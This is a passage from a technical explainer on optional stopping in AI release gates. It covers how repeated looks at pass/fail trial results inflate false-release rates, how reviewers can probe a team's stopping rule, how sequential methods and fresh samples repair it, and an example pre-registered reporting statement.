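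Neither rule depends on whether the score is good or bad, whereas the running gate stops only when the score is good. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop at a set precision from rules that stop when a posterior probability crosses a decision boundary. A team that released a system the first time the upper end of optstop's interval fell below 10% would be using the second kind of rule, and it could learn little about false releases from the experiments on precision.

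Pilditch also notes that the stopping rule principle applies only if the prior does not depend on the data. The group-level model meets this requirement, but the prior for a single item shifts towards the success rate observed so far. He calls this a form of regularisation rather than a true prior, and defends it by arguing that its influence fades. With the default settings, the prior no longer depends on the data after 14 repetitions of an item.

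#### The safeguard for rare successes

A low score can look precise because the rare successes have not happened yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the levelling-off rule five times as strict. In a simplified version with a uniform prior and no successes, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 trials without the safeguard, and meets the same target after 348 trials with it.

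This protection applies at only one end of the scale. Pilditch reasons that a rare success can reveal a dangerous capability, whereas rare failures matter less when a model can clearly do the task. But rare failures are what matter for a release gate. If a team records passes as 1 and failures as 0, it gets no extra caution for a system that fails 0.5% of the time. It should record failures as 1 instead, though even then the protection does nothing for estimated failure rates between 1% and 10%.

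#### Savings and coverage

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each had about 200 items with ten repetitions, or roughly 2,000 trials. All the trials ran to the end while the software recorded where it would have stopped, so the shortened and full results from the same run could be compared. Early stopping would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and by between 59% and 84% for pass/fail scores. The shortened and full scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

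AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a summary for evaluators, reports that these savings did not affect the score estimates. The paper's statistical tests support this less strongly for pass/fail scores. The average effect of stopping across all nine settings was well within 2 percentage points, but the individual tests were inconclusive at that margin for two of the three pass/fail settings. Pilditch attributes this to how little information a single pass or fail contains. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so this experiment did not test the safeguard.

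Agreement with the full run also doesn't guarantee coverage of the true rate, because the full run has sampling error too. In a separate simulation with known true rates, the 94% credible intervals for pass/fail scores contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to finite-sample calibration rather than a flaw in the model, citing as evidence that an alternative hierarchical model had almost the same coverage, 81%.

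Whatever its cause, this gap matters for a release gate. A 94% interval should miss the true rate 6% of the time, and these missed it about 20% of the time. If the misses fell equally on both sides, the upper limit would be too low in about 10% of cases instead of 3%. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees an interval's width, not its frequentist coverage. A team can use optstop to decide when an estimate is precise enough. But before comparing the upper limit with a 10% requirement, the team should simulate its own gate at a true failure rate of 10% and count how often the gate allows a release.

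## Which reviewer objections hold, and what answers them?

Suppose a team releases a system after 29 trials without a failure and reports a 95% upper bound of 9.8%. A reviewer asks whether the team fixed the number of trials in advance. If it did not, the reviewer needs to know after which trials the team could have released the system, and what it would have done if one of the 29 trials had failed. The team may truthfully answer that it looked at the bound only once, but that isn't enough, because the same record can come from procedures with very different error rates.

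| What the team would have done after a failure | Chance of releasing a system that fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|
| Hold the system | 4.7% |
| Continue to trial 46 and release with one failure | 7.2% |
| Follow the running gate to trial 89 | 11.5% |
| Discard the results and start again, for up to three runs | 13.5% |

### Possible looks and actual looks

A gate's false-release probability includes every look at which it could have released the system. A run that ends at trial 29 uses only one of the running gate's chances to release, but runs with an early failure continue to the later ones. In the same way, an exam that allows three attempts passes more unprepared students than an exam that allows one, even though some of them pass at the first attempt.

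The team can defend its release if it can show that it would have held the system back after any failure. The exact bound for a release at the first look is 9.8%, regardless of later looks. But if the first look was at trial 29, the exact bound after one failure in 46 trials is about 11%, higher than the roughly 9.9% that the ordinary formula gives. A gate that used exact bounds could therefore release a system at trial 29 but not at trial 46, whereas the running gate would release it at either.

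If no written plan or source code shows what the team would have done after a failure, the reviewer can look at earlier releases. If the team extended tests after failures then, the reviewer should assume that it would have done so again. A Bayesian may object that the posterior does not depend on what the team would have done, but the false-release probability does, even for a gate that uses a posterior.

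### Common replies

The objection "We stopped because the result was obvious" holds only if the result also clears a stricter bound. The running gate stops at the first trial where its bound passes, so the evidence is only just sufficient by a standard that ignores the other looks. The likelihood-ratio gate is stricter and needs 32 trials without a failure, so a record of 29 does not pass. A record of 60 passes easily, and a system that fails 10% of the time has a 0.18% chance of producing one.

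The objection that the interval is only descriptive holds for the count but not for the 95%. "No failures in 29 trials" is true however the trials ended, whereas the 95% is a claim about how often the procedure gives a correct bound. The team also used the bound to decide on release, since it would not have released the system with a bound of 12%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which proposes reliability certificates for systems of several AI agents, classifies ending tests the first time a reliability dashboard shows a good result as optional stopping. Calling the dashboard descriptive doesn't change that. The team can report the count and the reason for stopping without an interval, but then it has not shown that the system meets the 10% requirement.

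A reviewer may object that the team looks only once a week, but the calendar time between looks makes no difference to the false-release probability. Suppose the team in the running example completes ten trials a week and reads the Clopper-Pearson bound every Friday. By trial 90 it has looked nine times, and its false-release probability is 9.3%, which is lower than with a look after every trial but still nearly twice the stated 5%.

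*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulates a gate that decides whether a new robot-control policy should replace the old one. The gate checked the results infrequently, once every 100 episodes up to 1,200. With an ordinary test for paired pass/fail results, in 16.1% of runs it still promoted a new policy that was no better than the old one, about three times the nominal rate.

Two sequential tests reduced this to 0.3% and 0.7%, but they detected a real improvement of 8 percentage points in only 61% and 86% of runs. Both tests used much less than the permitted 5%, probably in part because they also guard against looks that would never happen at this gate. A weekly schedule with a firm end date is therefore a good reason to use a group sequential design, which can use the full 5% on the planned looks.

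One objection is that the team required a minimum sample first. This lowers the running gate's probability of a false release by trial 89, but only to 7.9% with a minimum of 61 trials and 6.4% with a minimum of 76. It falls to 5.0% only when the minimum equals the last permitted trial, which leaves a single look. Clopper-Pearson's conservatism doesn't lower these figures further, because they already include it.

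A better reply is that the team calibrated the whole procedure, including its stopping rule. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) describes a neural network that examines a three-dimensional object step by step and stops once its confidence crosses a threshold. The paper acknowledges that stopping at the first crossing is a valid concern for reviewers, so it sets the threshold using scores from the moment of stopping, not separate scores for each step. A release team can do the same if its complete rule is specific enough to calculate how often it would release a system with a 10% failure rate.

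### "We stopped for precision, not for a result"

This reply has more merit. It describes target-width stopping, which ends the trials based only on the interval's width. Nordin and Schultzberg (2024), in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, analyze this rule for the difference in averages between a treated and an untreated group. They prove that an ordinary interval's coverage approaches its stated level as the target width shrinks towards zero. The rule uses the estimated variance, not the estimated difference, so a lucky difference doesn't end the experiment.

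With a practical target width, however, coverage is usually too low. Nordin and Schultzberg explain that an experiment stops too early when its variance estimate is too low, but never when the estimate is too high, so the interval at the stopping time is too narrow on average. In *Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules*, Singham and Schruben (2012) calculated the coverage for independent, normally distributed data and found it below the stated level for most common settings. The sample mean of such data is independent of the variances that determine when to stop, so the loss of coverage cannot come from stopping when the mean is favourable.

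For a failure rate, precision is harder to separate from the result, because the variance depends on the rate itself. Suppose a team stops as soon as the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is at most 10 percentage points wide. With no failures, the interval starts at zero, so its width equals its upper limit. The team therefore stops at trial 36, when the upper limit first falls below 10%, just as it would if it were stopping for that result.

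After one failure, the interval reaches the target width at trial 54, with an upper limit of 9.9%. With two or more failures, the lower limit is far enough above zero that the interval reaches the target width while its upper limit is still above 10%. If the team then releases a system only when the upper limit is below 10%, a release can happen at just two points. For a system that fails 10% of the time, the probability is

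$$0.9^{36}+36\times0.1\times0.9^{53}=2.3\%+1.4\%=3.6\%$$

after rounding. The upper limit should be too low at most 2.5% of the time. If the team instead acted whenever this limit first fell below 10%, the error would be 5.4% by trial 89 and would keep growing. The width rule does less harm because it also stops the runs with more failures, before they have another chance to pass.

#### Restoring the coverage

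Singham and Schruben recommend raising the confidence level in the stopping rule, which they find works better than reducing the target width. *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means* (2008) applies the same idea to failure rates. Its method samples in stages until a Clopper-Pearson interval with a reduced error level is narrow enough, then reports that interval. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) finds the right error level by repeatedly halving the range of candidates until the coverage at the stopping time is high enough.

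The reviewer should also ask whether the stated coverage holds at every failure rate. In *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017) minimize the average number of trials for a given coverage, but they average both the number of trials and the coverage over a prior distribution. They warn that the coverage may not hold at each individual rate, and a gate with a 10% limit requires it to hold at 10%.

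A target width that suits middling rates may also be useless near the limit. An interval of ±10 percentage points cannot distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 10% one. Yaacoub and colleagues therefore propose a "tandem-width" rule, under which testing stops at a wide interval unless the estimate is close to 0% or 100%, in which case it continues until the interval is much narrower. The estimate then affects when testing stops, but they calibrate both widths for repeated looks.

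#### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) tests a language model on items from a fixed pool until the confidence interval for the model's score is narrow enough. Its intervals come from e-processes, so they remain valid at every look. In a simulation with a target width of 5 percentage points, the nominal 95% intervals of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true score in 16.1% of runs, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods.

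The 16.1% reflects both target-width stopping and the way Cer-Eval groups test items. Cer-Eval revises the groups using the same results from which it calculates the interval, but its proof assumes fixed groups. A reviewer should ask about this separately, since a team could make the same mistake with a fixed number of trials.

Validity at every look also requires fewer items than it might seem. CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer items than a standard e-process by choosing informative items and using a smaller model to predict the remaining results. On one benchmark, it reached the target after a median of 3,242 items from a pool of 115,700.

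### Objections to the sequential methods

A bound that accounts for repeated looks may still be invalid if its other assumptions fail. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested its e-process on 8,000 simulated sequences of 500 tasks each, using a system exactly at the required reliability. For each of six betting strategies, at most 4.71% of the sequences ever reached the limit for a nominal 5% error rate. This is good evidence that the code works. But the simulated tasks were independent and had a constant success rate, so the test does not show what happens when real tasks violate these assumptions.

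**Drift.** A confidence sequence describes the system's failure rate during the trials, but that rate may change afterwards. Monitoring the inputs after release will not always reveal the change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated changes in a fraud-detection dataset of about 590,000 transactions, where the true outcomes arrive 30 to 180 days late. His monitor detected every change that affected the inputs, but none in which the same inputs began to lead to different outcomes. After a system passes a release gate, input monitoring could likewise miss a rise in failures if, for example, users keep making the same requests but an outside tool starts returning wrong answers. The team needs new graded trials to detect this.

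**Correlated trials.** Running ten near-copies of each prompt in a row undermines the fixed plan of 29 trials as badly as it undermines the likelihood-ratio gate. The 29 trials then cover only three different prompts, so a system that fails on 10% of prompts has a 73% chance of recording no failures.

Suppose a team reuses a test set of 100 randomly drawn prompts, and the system always gives the same result on the same prompt. If the true failure rate is 10%, there is a 45% chance that the system fails on nine or fewer of them. If it does, its failure rate on this set is below 10%, so a gate that keeps sampling from the set and counts repeats as new evidence can eventually release the system.

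CELEUS adds an allowance for the difference between the pool and the wider population. With 500 items, this allowance alone extends the interval by 6.6 points on each side. An interval 5 points wide in total therefore needs a pool of at least 3,506 items, however many times the team tests each one. If the pool runs out first, CELEUS reports that it did not reach the target precision.

Developers can also fit a system to a test set by using the test results to guide repairs. Lonkar recommends a log that records which candidate used which test items and whether the developers saw the results. A reviewer can then check whether a supposedly fresh sample was fresh.

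If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, a system that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 5% of the time. The likelihood-ratio gate then has about a 53% chance of releasing it, and the fixed plan that allows four failures in 89 trials has a 54% chance. If the likelihood-ratio gate uses the mixture over rates below 10%, it is certain to release the system eventually. More data make the problem worse because they give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

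Lonkar proposes that both the grader and a trusted procedure, such as human review, grade a separate calibration sample of outputs. He asks for a new sample for each candidate because an update may change the style of the answers and therefore the mistakes the grader makes. If the team knows that the grader catches at least half of failures, it can require a recorded failure rate below 5%. A single-look Clopper-Pearson test would then need 59 clean trials instead of 29. If the team has only estimated the grader's accuracy, it must also reserve part of the test's 5% error probability for errors in that estimate.

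### Repair after unplanned peeking

A team that has already peeked can sometimes still get a valid bound. The right method depends on what the team recorded and whether the system is still available unchanged.

#### Recomputing a confidence sequence

The team can apply a confidence sequence or an e-process to the data it already has. The team doesn't need to know how often anyone looked, because the guarantee covers every look. But the method's settings must not depend on the results.

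After 29 clean trials, the likelihood-ratio gate with a guess of 1% gives evidence of 15.9, and the mixture over rates below 10% gives 6.8. Both are below 20, so neither supports the release. A guess of 0% gives 21.2, which would be enough, but a team that makes this guess because it has seen no failures has tuned the method to the data. The team should use settings from an earlier plan or a default from previous systems, rather than try several and report whichever one passes.

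If the recheck fails, the team can continue testing the same system. Three more clean trials are enough with a guess of 1%, and 14 with the mixture.

#### Dividing the error over the looks

The team can divide the 5% among the looks afterwards if something other than the results limited their number, such as a release calendar with ten weekly reviews. It has to divide by ten even if it stopped at the third review, because the other seven were possible. At the 0.5% level, a record with no failures must last 51 trials, rather than the 39 that dividing by three would require.

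Splitting the allowed error equally among the looks is the safest choice, because the division must not favour the look at which the system happened to pass. *ProbeID* (2026) does this in a gate that checks whether someone has replaced an external tool that an AI agent relies on. It sets its checkpoints in advance, at 8, 16 and so on up to 512 test queries, and gives each an equal share of a 5% error. The paper notes that confidence sequences would give tighter limits. If nobody limited the number of looks beforehand, counting them in the log afterwards cannot justify dividing the error among them.

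#### Drawing a fresh sample

The team can also freeze the system and run a fixed number of new trials on tasks not used in development. It may use the old results to choose the sample size, but it must base the decision on the new results alone. Whatever the earlier results were, a new test that requires 29 clean trials has at most a 4.7% chance of passing a system that fails the requirement.

Drawing a fresh sample works even if the old records are incomplete, but only if the team does it once. If the team draws another sample whenever one fails, it is repeating the test until it passes. Because it has only one attempt, the team should choose a sample large enough to give a good system a fair chance of passing. A system with a 1% failure rate has only a 75% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure.

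A fresh sample also corrects an exaggerated estimate. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* describes a robot policy that had a recorded lead of 5 percentage points, but a comparison found no detectable difference. The paper attributes the lead to selection noise.

### A reporting statement for the running gate

The example below uses the repaired gate with five release points and a 2% error at each. The team writes the first three paragraphs before the first trial and adds the last when testing ends.

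> The requirement is a failure rate below 10% on tasks drawn at random from last quarter's user requests, with near-copies removed. Developers have not seen these tasks. Build 214 stays unchanged during the trials, and a person checks every result that the automatic grader marks as a pass. The team can read the results after every trial, but the gate can release the build only at trial 38 with no failures, trial 56 with at most 1, trial 73 with at most 2, trial 88 with at most 3, or trial 103 with at most 4. If the build has not passed by trial 103, testing ends and the gate holds it. A build that fails exactly 10% of the time has a 4.9% chance of release under this rule, and worse builds have a lower chance. Every trial counts once it has started, and crashes and timeouts count as failures. Nobody may repeat a failed trial or restart the count. Any change to the build creates a new candidate,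 which needs new tasks and a new count. Build 214 is the third candidate for this release, and the gate held the first two under the same rule. If all three failed 10% of the time, the chance of releasing at least one would be about 14%. The gate released build 214 at trial 56, after one failure at trial 12. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate, calculated for this stopping rule, is 8.9%.
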